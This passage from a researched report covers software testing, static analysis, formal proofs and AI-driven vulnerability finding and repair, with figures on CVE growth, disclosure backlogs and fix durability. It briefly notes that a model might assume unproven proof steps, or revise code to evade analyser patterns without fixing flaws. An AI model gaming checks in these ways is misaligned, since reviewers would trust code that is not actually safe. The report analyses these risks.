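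Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. The stronger models in their sample overlapped less with others, so the best current ones might do better. But contest problems have unusually precise descriptions. Everyday requests are easier to misunderstand, and two models may well make the same wrong guess about a missing detail.

### Fuzzing, property-based testing and mutation testing

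Fuzzing supplies more test inputs. A common kind of fuzzer makes small changes to existing inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the program. It needs no expected answers if the test checks only that the program doesn't crash or misuse memory. Wu and colleagues report that Opad, a tool that looks only for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled wrong even though they passed their tests. Such tools can't detect a wrong answer that looks normal, such as an invoice that belongs to another customer.

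In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. A suitable rule for the invoice function is that a customer never receives an invoice with somebody else's name on it. The tool would try random pairs of customers and invoices and find a violation almost immediately. The hard part is thinking of the rule, which nobody had done for this function.

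The choice of inputs can also reflect the mistaken assumption. A rule that every existing invoice must download correctly would expose the six-digit limit only if the tool tries invoice numbers above 999,999. A programmer or model that wrote the function for six-digit numbers might also set the tool to generate only those.

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a slightly changed copy of the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If they still pass, they don't detect the change. In the discount function, a tool could change ">" to ">=". Both original tests would still pass, since orders of $200 and $50 cost the same either way. This would lead the programmer to ask what an order of exactly $100 should cost.

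Yu and colleagues measured how much tests aimed at specific mistakes add to ordinary coverage. Their first set of extra tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised this only to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those, which raised the number to 251. The tests usually ran the faulty code but often didn't check the right thing.

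The three methods would have different effects on the defects in the invoice function:

| Defect | Fuzzing | Property-based testing | Mutation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | Misses it, because nothing crashes | Finds it if somebody states the rule | Misses it, because there is no line to change |
| Six-digit limit | Finds it if a longer number causes a crash | Finds it if the inputs include longer numbers | Can draw attention to the limit if no test goes near it |
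| Secret phrase that releases any invoice | Misses it, because nothing crashes | Very unlikely to guess the phrase | Can draw attention to the line, because deleting it affects no test |

Mutation testing could help expose the backdoor because no ordinary test would contain the secret phrase. If the tool deleted the backdoor line, every test would still pass, giving a programmer reason to ask what the line was for. But the programmer would probably have many other mutants to check. The tests that Nogueira and colleagues built ran about 97% of the lines in their reference programs but caught only 86% of the mutants. Some of the surviving mutants were harmless changes that no test could have caught, and a programmer has to examine each survivor to identify them.

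## What can static analysis and formal proof catch?

Static analysis can catch faults that match a pattern somebody has already described. A formal proof can rule out a fault for every possible input, but only if somebody has stated the rule that the fault would break. In two tests on real vulnerabilities, one in C programs and one in Java, the best single analyser missed 47% to 87% of them, depending on the test and on what counted as a catch.

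### From patterns to taint tracking

The simplest analysers search for suspicious code, such as calls to a function that programmers often misuse. They are fast but can't tell a dangerous call from a harmless one. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) found in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* that one general rule produced 63% of the findings they counted from Semgrep, a popular analyser that relies largely on patterns.

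Taint tracking is more selective. The analyser marks as tainted any data that outsiders can supply, then follows it through the program. Anything the program builds from tainted data is also tainted. The analyser warns if tainted data reaches a dangerous operation without first passing through a step that makes it safe.

Liu and colleagues give an example from data-formulator, a Microsoft program for exploring data. Copilot added a feature that reads database tables whose names arrive in a user's request. In simplified form, the code does this:

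```python
for name in requested_names:
    db.execute("SELECT * FROM " + name)
```

A taint tracker marks the list of requested names as tainted because it comes from the user. Each name the loop takes from that list is also tainted, and so is the command the program builds from it. The database then runs the command, which is dangerous because nothing has checked the name, so the analyser warns of SQL injection.

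If the user asks for the table "orders", the command is harmless. But an attacker could send "orders; DROP TABLE orders", and a database that accepts two commands at once would delete the table.

The usual remedy for SQL injection is to send the user's text separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as a value. That doesn't work for a table name, which has to be part of the command. The programmer can instead check the name against a list of permitted tables, but the analyser will keep warning about the repaired code unless it recognises this check as a safeguard. In data-formulator, the flaw remained for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

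Taint tracking also can't show how much harm an attacker could do. The real code opens a database connection for the user's own session, so the harm depends on what that connection can access.

### Why the missing ownership check gets through

In the invoice function, the invoice number is tainted because it comes from the web address. The function sends it to the database as a value, so there is no SQL injection and the analyser correctly reports none. The function then reads an invoice and returns it, as it is supposed to.

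The same lines would be correct in a program for the company's accountants, who may see every invoice. They are unsafe on the customer website only because of a rule about who may see what. That rule is nowhere in the code, so the analyser cannot detect that the lines break it.

Tang and colleagues describe a similar case in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux. The fix involved a check for whether devices had bonded, meaning they had paired and stored keys for later use. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, has queries about authentication, but none covered this check.

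A company can write its own rule, for example that every function returning an invoice must first call `check_owner`. An analyser could then search the whole program for violations in minutes, and could check code that agents add later. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the analyser would still accept a `check_owner` function that makes the wrong comparison.

### Covering every run

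Abstract interpretation, a stronger method, replaces exact values with summaries such as ranges, so one calculation covers every possible run. For example, if a program chooses from a list of ten items using a number between 0 and 9, the analyser can work out that the program never reads past the end of the list.

The summaries also cause false alarms. Suppose a variable is always either −1 or 1. Its range is −1 to 1, which includes 0, so if the program divides by the variable, the analyser warns of a division by zero that can't happen. Storing the exact values instead of a range would remove this alarm, but would take far too much memory for a variable with billions of possible values.

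No amount of engineering can remove every such problem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever sends an invoice to the wrong customer. No analyser can answer such a question correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all of them.

No analyser can be perfect. If we add a last line that sends an invoice to the wrong customer to a program that otherwise sends no invoices, the new program makes this mistake only if the original finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether a program makes this mistake could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

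A general analyser must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer, and its designers can choose among these. Abstract interpretation can guarantee that it misses no fault of a certain type, but it raises more false alarms. Most security scanners are designed to raise fewer alarms, so they miss some faults. Analysers can also give no answer because they run out of time. In one test, CodeQL had produced nothing for Binutils, a set of programming tools, after more than two weeks.

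Rice's theorem doesn't set a minimum failure rate. An analyser could be right about nearly every program people write, so the theorem can't explain why current tools miss most real vulnerabilities.

### How many real vulnerabilities do analysers find?

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022), which reported the Binutils failure, tested six analysers on 27 C programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Under the most generous scoring rule, a tool got credit for flagging any function that the vulnerability affected, even for an unrelated reason. The strictest rule required it to flag every affected function and name the right class of flaw. The best tool, a commercial one, found 53% of the vulnerabilities under the most generous rule and 20% under the strictest.

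Combining tools raised these figures to 70% and 31%, but also produced many more warnings to check. Under the generous rule, the best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool and flagged another 15% of the 55,203 functions. That is roughly 240 more functions to examine for each extra vulnerability.

Results for Java were worse. *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free tools on 165 real vulnerabilities. The best tool found 12.7%, and all seven together found 29.1%. The tool that did best on artificial examples found only one of the real vulnerabilities.

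Artificial examples are easier because the untrusted input and the dangerous operation are usually a few lines apart. In one real case that Li and colleagues describe, one function stored a file path and another used it later, so an analyser had to connect the two. Of the 117 vulnerabilities that every tool missed, 90 were of types the tools had rules for, but the rules were too simple. The researchers considered only 24 hard for static analysis in general. Better rules could therefore help a lot, despite Rice's theorem.

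A tool can also flag the right place without detecting the actual fault. One Java tool found 17 vulnerabilities under the strict rule, but it still reported 16 of them in the repaired programs.

Tang and colleagues looked for the same problem on a much larger scale, using about 10,000 vulnerable versions of C and C++ programs and 10,000 repaired ones. They counted a version as flagged if the tool raised at least one qualifying warning in the files under examination:

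| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer (Meta's analyser), 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

The newer CodeQL flagged nearly three times as many vulnerable versions as the old one, but also nearly three times as many repaired versions, so the increase doesn't show that it is better at telling them apart. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged clearly more vulnerable versions than repaired ones.

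The test is harsh, however, because a repaired version may contain other flaws that deserve a warning. For some vulnerable versions, the researchers also counted warnings in files that the repair never touched, which would hide some of the tools' ability to tell the versions apart. The results show that counting warnings is a poor way to judge whether code is safe, but not that analysers are useless.

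A tool can also produce a clean report without analyzing any code. In some of the cases that Tang and colleagues examined closely, Infer recorded no source files but still produced a valid, empty report. Semgrep reported success on every run, although in 79% of cases it had failed to parse part of the code or timed out on a rule.

### False alarms

Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, ran 124 CodeQL security queries on 167 vulnerable versions of Java programs. The ten noisiest queries raised 19,456 alerts that did not match the known vulnerability, or about 117 per version. At five minutes per alert, checking one version would take a programmer almost ten hours. Some of these alerts may have pointed to real flaws that had not been recorded, but the researchers reviewed 500 of the reported paths and locations by hand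 and explained why each was a false alarm.

In 37% of the 500, the program had a safeguard that CodeQL did not recognise, or could not reach the dangerous state for some other reason. Another 29% were in a harmless setting, such as test code. In 28%, CodeQL treated data as untrusted although it came from someone the program could reasonably trust, such as an administrator.

Sajadi and colleagues then rewrote the queries to recognise these situations. The new queries removed 82% of the false alarms the researchers had reviewed but only 16% of all the old queries' findings, and they missed one of eight correct findings. Safeguards differ between projects, so a rule that recognises one company's login check won't recognise another's.

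Coding agents can do some of this adaptation. Codex and Claude Code were each given 50 tasks of adapting a query to a new project, and each succeeded on more than half with the rewritten queries as templates, compared with 28% without them.

False alarms draw attention away from real flaws. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed 246 security analysers in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* and concluded that attackers could rarely exploit the vulnerabilities these tools detect.

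### Combining analysers with language models

If weak rules cause most misses, language models could help by writing better ones. *QLCoder* (2025) had a model write CodeQL queries for known vulnerabilities. In 53.4% of cases, the query found the vulnerability and raised no alarm on the repaired program. In a related comparison, CodeQL's standard queries found 20% of the 130 vulnerabilities. Because people had already found the flaws *QLCoder* used, its result doesn't show that the model could find new ones as often. Such queries are most useful for finding other copies of the same mistake.

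*QLPro* (2025) offers some evidence that static analysis combined with a language model can find new flaws. Its combination of CodeQL and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found six vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, and developers had confirmed two of them by publication. It also found 41 known vulnerabilities, compared with 24 for CodeQL's official rules. Models have improved greatly since then.

There is less evidence on how many flaws analysers miss in AI-written code. Studies such as Veracode's use an analyser to count flaws, so they can't measure what it misses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covered only some of the weakness types selected for study, and describes the others as difficult for static analysis.

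Surikov tested whether analysers help a model repair its own code. Four Claude models revised their programs using comments from another model, and analyser warnings fell by 42%. When the models also received the analysers' reports, warnings fell by 57%. Between 15% and 22% of the revisions introduced a new type of warning. Surikov measured the results with the same analysers, so a revision that avoided the patterns they detect without fixing the flaw would have counted as a success.

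### Making a mistake impossible to write

A type system prevents certain faults by giving every value a type, such as number or text. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects code that uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow. The programmer has to fix the error before there is a program to release.

The Rust language applies this idea to memory. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and rejects code that could use the memory after releasing it. When the compiler can't check something in advance, such as whether a position is inside a list, the program checks it while running and stops if it is not. Such a check would have stopped the program at the faulty copy behind Heartbleed, before it sent out its memory. Rust programmers can bypass some of the protection in sections marked "unsafe", so those sections need closer review.

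Google has been writing more of Android in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. These figures are more convincing than most in this field because they cover years of real use by very many people.

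Google also estimates that its Rust code has about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. Part of this gap could exist because the Rust code is newer. But if flaws last four years on average, as assumed earlier, the difference between nine-month-old and ten-year-old code would explain a factor of only about five.

The Hacker News also quotes Google as saying that it rolls back Rust changes a quarter as often and that they spend 25% less time in review. This comparison is weaker because programmers may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work.

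Memory safety doesn't prevent the missing permission check in the invoice function. Most websites already use memory-safe languages such as Python and JavaScript, and they still have missing permission checks. But a team can apply the same principle to permissions. For example, the only function that fetches invoices could require both an invoice number and the logged-in customer, and return nothing unless they match. An agent that adds a new invoice page then can't omit the check, as long as it has no other way to reach the database.

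*SoK* supports this approach. It graded 15 proposed ways to reduce the danger from vulnerabilities and found the best evidence for established secure design practices. Methods that rely on language models had been measured the least.

### What a proof guarantees

A formal proof shows by logical steps that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step.

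The discount function from the discussion of testing shows how a proof differs from a set of tests. Under its specification, an order of at least $100 costs 90% of its amount, and a smaller order costs the full amount. The faulty code discounts only orders above $100. To prove the code correct, one can divide all orders into three cases. The code meets the specification for orders above or below $100. For an order of exactly $100, the code charges $100 but the specification requires $90, so the proof fails.

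Once a programmer corrects the comparison, the proof covers every order, including amounts no tester would think to try. The proof still depends on a correct specification. If the specification also used "more than $100", the checker would accept a proof that the faulty function is correct.

A specification can also be true but incomplete. A function that never returns any invoice would satisfy the rule "No customer receives another customer's invoice," so the team must also require that customers receive their own invoices when they ask for them.

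A proof can also miss defects that lie in its assumptions or in parts of the system it doesn't model. A proof about the invoice function depends on the login system identifying the customer correctly and the database listing the right owner. A proof about the discount might treat amounts as exact numbers, whereas the running program rounds them. A proof that a password check always gives the right answer doesn't cover how long the check takes, and the password function in SusVibes revealed usernames through that timing. A proof about the public code of XZ Utils would not have covered the released packages, which contained an essential part of the backdoor.

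Finally, the tools can be wrong. A defect in the proof checker could let it accept an invalid proof, and a defect in the compiler could turn correct code into a faulty program. Many proof languages also let an author assume a step without proving it. A model that can't complete a proof might use this option, so a team should have the checker list every assumption and should read that list before relying on the result.

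### Would cheap proofs make specifications the hard part?

Proofs have traditionally taken much more work than the code they cover, so few teams outside safety-critical fields have written them. If language models make proofs easy to write, people will still have to decide what to prove.

Some specifications take almost no thought to write because they are the same for nearly every program. One is that a function never crashes or reads outside its memory, whatever input it receives. A tool could try to prove this for thousands of functions without any information about their purpose. The proof would have failed on OpenSSL's heartbeat code, which would have exposed Heartbleed. The invoice function would pass, because it can return a stranger's invoice without crashing or reading outside its memory.

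Other specifications apply to a particular program but are much shorter than its code. A sorting function must return the same items in the right order, and a compression program must be able to restore the original file exactly. A fast version of either may be long and hard to follow, but a reviewer who trusts the proof can read the one-sentence specification instead of the code. Proofs that took little effort to produce would save the most review time on programs like these.

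The saving would be smaller for ordinary business software. A complete specification of a company's discounts, refunds and taxes might be as long as the program, and just as easy to get wrong. It would also need updating whenever the company changed its rules.

Making proofs easier to produce would not create this difficulty, however, because the unwritten ownership rule also hampered the ordinary checks. Proofs can eliminate the separate problem of code that breaks a written rule. Heartbleed and the missing address check in Cloudflare's login library both broke published standards. Somebody would still have had to translate each standard into logic, but one translation could serve every program that implements the standard.

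A model could also write the specification, with the same risk as when it writes both code and tests. A person who knows the business but not formal logic could check the specification by answering questions about particular cases, such as "What should an order of exactly $100 cost?" This is much easier than judging whether a page of logic is correct.

Writing a specification can also make an assumption explicit. To prove that the invoice function works, its author would have to state that it works for invoice numbers from 1 to 999,999. The proof would remain valid after the company passed that limit, but it wouldn't cover invoice 1,000,000. A programmer could find the limit in advance by searching the specifications, and a tool could warn the company as its invoice numbers approached the limit.

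## Can AI find and repair hidden defects faster than it adds them?

AI can now find hidden vulnerabilities faster than many software projects fix them. Nobody knows whether the total number of hidden defects is rising or falling, because AI also writes much of the new code and undiscovered defects aren't recorded.

### A simple model

Suppose programmers add 100 hidden defects a year to a company's software, and each stays there for four years on average, close to the mean vulnerability lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. A defect counts until somebody fixes it, even if it has already been reported. If old and new defects are equally likely to be fixed next, programmers fix them at a rate of a quarter of the total per year. The total settles at 400, because a quarter of 400 equals the 100 defects added each year.

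In general, if programmers add *a* defects a year and the mean lifetime is *L* years, a stock of *H* defects changes by *a* − *H*/*L* per year and settles at *H* = *aL*. The numbers below are only illustrations:

| Situation | New defects per year | Mean lifetime | Hidden defects in the long run | Fixes per year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4 years | 400 | 100 |
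| Three times as many new defects | 300 | 4 years | 1,200 | 300 |
| The same, with faster repair | 300 | 16 months | 400 | 300 |
| Faster repair alone | 100 | 16 months | 133 | 100 |

If AI tripled the number of new defects, the stock would rise slowly, to about 580 after one year and 900 after four. The company could keep it at 400 only by cutting the mean lifetime to 16 months. A tripling may be too pessimistic. If new defects rose by 37%, in line with the growth in pull requests that DX measured, the stock would settle at 548, and cutting the mean lifetime to 2.9 years would keep it at 400.

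The number of fixes per year is a poor measure of how many hidden defects remain, because in the long run it equals the number of new defects per year, however long defects last before repair. If faster repair were the only change, fixes would jump from 100 a year to 300 and then fall back to 100 as the old defects ran out. A temporary surge in fixes is therefore better news than a lasting one, which would mean that more defects were being added.

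The model also assumes that programmers can fix more defects whenever people find more. If the company can fix only 250 a year and adds 300, the stock grows by 50 a year, however good the search is.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the oldest flaw the model had found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

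The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, a protocol that numbers the bytes one computer sends to another. An option called SACK lets the receiver report which ranges of bytes have arrived, so the sender can resend only the gaps. OpenBSD keeps a list of those gaps.

The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but not the start, which was normally harmless. A later line added a new gap to the end of the list and assumed that the list still contained a gap. That assumption could fail only if a number was both lower than one value and higher than a larger one, which looks impossible.

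However, TCP's numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. One o'clock comes after eleven, but this comparison works only for hours less than six apart. Genuine TCP numbers are always close enough. Because the check was missing, a malformed message could make both comparisons come out true, and the computer would crash.

The repair that OpenBSD (2026) published on 25 March adds the missing check and makes the later line confirm that the list has a gap. In the old code, a comment beside that line read "it's not NULL", meaning that the gap existed. That assumption had been false from the start, so the defect was a slip, like Heartbleed.

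Niels Provos wrote the code in 1998. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls that he had reviewed it, added it to OpenBSD and forgotten about it. To find the defect, later reviewers would have had to connect two mistakes that were harmless separately, and then doubt a reassuring comment. Testing was unlikely to help either. Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that a fuzzer would have had to produce a number about two billion away from any normal one.

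The flaw was old but not very serious. It let an attacker crash a machine but not steal data from it. OpenBSD classed the repair as a reliability fix, and Plura thinks probably nobody ever exploited the flaw in an attack.

Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and made several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Provos later found the flaw again with two public Claude models and GLM 5.1, which anyone can download. His result is weaker evidence of what those models can discover, because he already knew the flaw was there.

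### What changed in the public records

*SoK*, the survey of AI in vulnerability research, compares a decade of public vulnerability records with people's expectations of how AI would affect them. New CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated high or critical severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026.

Very little of this increase can be attributed directly to AI. Only 268 records from 2025 credit an AI system with the discovery, compared with 2,290 from January to October 2026, which is less than 5% of the 50,111 additional records. The true share is probably much higher, because most records don't name any tool and more than half don't name a finder. The number of different people and organisations credited also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326, and many of them may have used AI without mentioning it.

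A rise in recorded flaws could mean that people are searching better or that programmers are adding more flaws. The age of the flaws helps separate these explanations. From July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws that were at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. AI-written code can't explain this increase, because coding agents did not exist ten years ago. Old flaws also rose as a share of the total by 6 to 9 percentage points, whereas their share would have fallen if new flaws had caused most of the overall rise.

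This is good evidence that searching for bugs has improved, but it covers only some software. The researchers knew the age of most bugs in the Linux kernel, but of only 2–3% of other bugs.

### Finding is faster, but fixing is not

The time from report to fix has barely changed. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports to software companies, the median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but it is based on only 28 fixes.

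Four months is short compared with a lifetime of several years, so finding flaws sooner could still reduce lifetimes a lot. The bigger problem is the reports that never lead to a fix, which these medians leave out. *SoK* compares how several programmes fared when they reported flaws to outside maintainers:

| Source of the reports | How they were sent | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
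| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, a Linux fuzzing service without AI (within 90 days) | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, checked by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Across the surveyed programmes, maintainers fixed 58–94% of curated reports and 5–26% of those sent in bulk. The syzbot figures are from 2019 to 2023, so AI did not create this problem. The programmes differ in the software they cover and in how severe, valid and recent their reports are, so sending fewer reports would not necessarily get more flaws fixed. Anthropic's checked reports led to more than five times as many fixes as Big Sleep's, and in the stock model the number of fixes matters more than the share of reports fixed. But maintainers also spend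 time on reports they don't act on.

The backlog of vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported and that had no known fix roughly tripled between 22 May and 2 November, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes, according to Anthropic (2026).

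Maintainers had not had time to deal with many of the later reports, but this can't explain the whole backlog. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May, 60% of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Anthropic may not know about some fixes, and some of the reports sent directly to maintainers may be false alarms. Of the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, 94.2% were real. The models had produced almost 38,000 candidates in total, so most were still unchecked.

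Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies that search their own code seem to do better. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, but CVE records are consistent with its figures. Records that software makers issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while those from third parties rose 1.6-fold.

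A fix also protects only the people who install it. *SoK* quotes an estimate from Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. In tests, AI systems have built attacks from public fixes within hours, but so far the time from disclosure to the first recorded attacks has not become noticeably shorter.

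### Will the flaws run out?

Some security experts expect the surge in reports to end once AI has searched the existing code. This would happen if vulnerabilities are sparse enough that each fix noticeably reduces the number left. If they are plentiful, people could keep finding them for decades without making the software much safer.

Researchers have used OpenBSD to study this question for twenty years. In 2005, Eric Rescorla studied mature software and found no clear sign that flaws were running out. A year later, Ozment and Schechter found that flaws were running out in OpenBSD after years of careful audits. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 263 vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that the number of remaining vulnerabilities was falling, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older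 code.

Right-censoring makes such a decline hard to establish. If a program always contained 400 flaws with a mean lifetime of four years, people would have found about 285 of those present five years before a study ended, but only 88 of those present one year before. The program would seem to have become much safer even though nothing had changed.

Mythos Preview's results are evidence against the view that OpenBSD was nearly free of flaws. The SACK flaw was in the code throughout the period Shi and colleagues studied, but it can't be among their 263 vulnerabilities because nobody had found it yet. But Carlini and colleagues don't give the severity of the several dozen other findings, and a few dozen is not many for an entire operating system. The flaws that remained after the audits may mostly have been ones that people couldn't find.

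The number of flaws that seem to remain also depends on which model is used to search for them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla found its 271 with Mythos Preview only two versions later. If Opus 4.6 had stopped finding new flaws, that would have shown the limits of the model, and Firefox could still have had hundreds.

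A better test is how often separate searches find the same flaws. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found a fifth of the flaws the first team found. If it also found a fifth of the flaws the first team missed, there were about 200 in total. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when they use similar models.

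Some separate searches are already finding the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck noticed that projects had fixed several of the flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reported them. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks. Nobody has used such cases to estimate how many flaws remain. *SoK* found no sign that flaws were running out in the code where it could date them, and the number of new records was still rising in October.

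Even if the old flaws ran out, programmers would keep adding new ones. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, partly because they can use the same models to find bugs before releasing new code. In the stock model, if programmers using AI wrote 300 defects a year but AI caught half of them before release, the stock would settle at 600 instead of 1,200, even if nobody fixed old defects any faster.

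### Removing many flaws at once

In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, an Anthropic employee, argues that fixing flaws one by one is the wrong approach because so many have the same cause. He describes an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database command was open to SQL injection. His team wrote one function that ran the commands safely, changed every command to use it, and added an automatic check that rejected any other way of running them. Within a week or two they had removed thousands of vulnerabilities, and the check prevented new ones of the same kind.

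In the stock model, a change like this removes a large part of the stock and reduces the number of new defects, including in code that agents write later. It works only for flaws that follow a pattern, which Gaynor thinks include six of the ten types that attackers exploited most in 2025. It would not have covered the OpenBSD flaw's combination of mistakes, although a memory-safe language would have prevented the faulty write.

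Provos would rather limit what attackers can do after finding a flaw. For example, a company can block its servers from contacting unknown addresses, which makes it harder for an intruder to download more tools. He estimates that three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the publicly reported breaches he analysed. These controls used to require several scarce specialists. He argues that one engineer with AI can now do most of the work, but he gives no measurements of that saving.

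### Do AI-written fixes hold up?

There is much less evidence about AI-written fixes than about AI's ability to find flaws. The best result in *SoK* comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service that repairs code for selected partners. A reported 0.53% of its fixes were later rolled back. Open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender agent by October 2025. In the Patch the Planet programme, maintainers accepted 69% of the proposed patches.

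Other evidence in the survey is less favourable. In one benchmark study, a language model working on its own introduced new vulnerabilities while fixing bugs. According to a 2026 report from the password company 1Password, AI-written patches for complex, new vulnerabilities are often flawed.

People's fixes also fail. *SoK* cites Li and Paxson's finding that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes, all from before coding agents, did not fully remove the vulnerability. This figure is not comparable with the Defense Factory's 0.53%, because programmers roll back a fix when they notice that it causes trouble, such as a broken feature. An incomplete fix usually causes no visible trouble, so it stays.

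In the model, if a share *p* of fixes each leave or add one hidden defect, the stock of hidden defects settles at *aL*/(1 − *p*) instead of *aL*. A stock of 400 would become 430 with *p* at 7% and 500 with *p* at 20%. Occasional bad fixes therefore do less harm than a long delay before good ones. The model may understate the harm, though, because people are less likely to search again for a flaw they think they have removed.

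Researchers could measure how well real AI-written fixes last by following them for several years. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable sample of 448 security advisories on GitHub that refer to commits crediting a coding agent, including many for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most are from 2026, so it is too early to know how many of the vulnerabilities will need another fix.

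### Will better models make technical debt cheap to repay?

If models keep improving, a team could leave its untidy code alone and have a better model clean it up later. In the invoice example, removing the copied code would take 10 hours, and keeping it adds 1 hour to every change. Suppose next year's model will cut the repair to 2 hours. If the team expects five changes in the meantime, waiting adds 5 hours to those changes and saves 8 on the repair, so the team should wait. If it expects fifty changes, waiting adds 50 hours and still saves only 8, so it should make the repair now.

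The case for waiting is weaker once models stop improving quickly. If AI cuts both the repair time and the extra work per change by 80%, the repair falls from 10 hours to 2 and the extra work from 1 hour to 0.2. The repair is still worthwhile if the team expects more than ten further changes.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do this work. Liu and colleagues found that AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added. *SoK* reports that one company used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a remote login program. Chainguard's *The hardest fork* argues that maintaining large numbers of neglected open-source components was impossible a year earlier and that AI has made it practical. Chainguard sells maintained software, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

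Larger repairs are less certain. Research cited in *SoK* has used language models to translate C programs into safe Rust, but only programs of a few thousand lines. Agents did move all of Bun to Rust, with its existing tests to check their work. Many old programs have no comparable tests, and those are often the ones that most need repair.

Restructuring code can also make a latent defect worse. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that began as a bug in 2003. The bug became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Any model that cleans up old code on a large scale could also turn a bug into a vulnerability, and existing tests might well still pass.

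Repairing Cunningham's original kind of debt, code that lags behind what the team knows, can require knowledge of the business. A model can merge two copies of the invoice layout without knowing much about the company. But to decide whether six digits are still enough for an invoice number, it needs to know how fast the company is growing, which even a better model can't learn from the code.

Nobody appears to have published an independent study of how much technical debt AI removes in real projects, or of whether later changes become easier as a result. The closest evidence is the *SlopCodeBench* experiment, in which GPT 5.5 wrote much tidier code when asked but then solved fewer of the later steps. A fair test would measure how easy later changes are as well as how tidy the code is, because an agent could remove thousands of code smells without making a team's work any faster.
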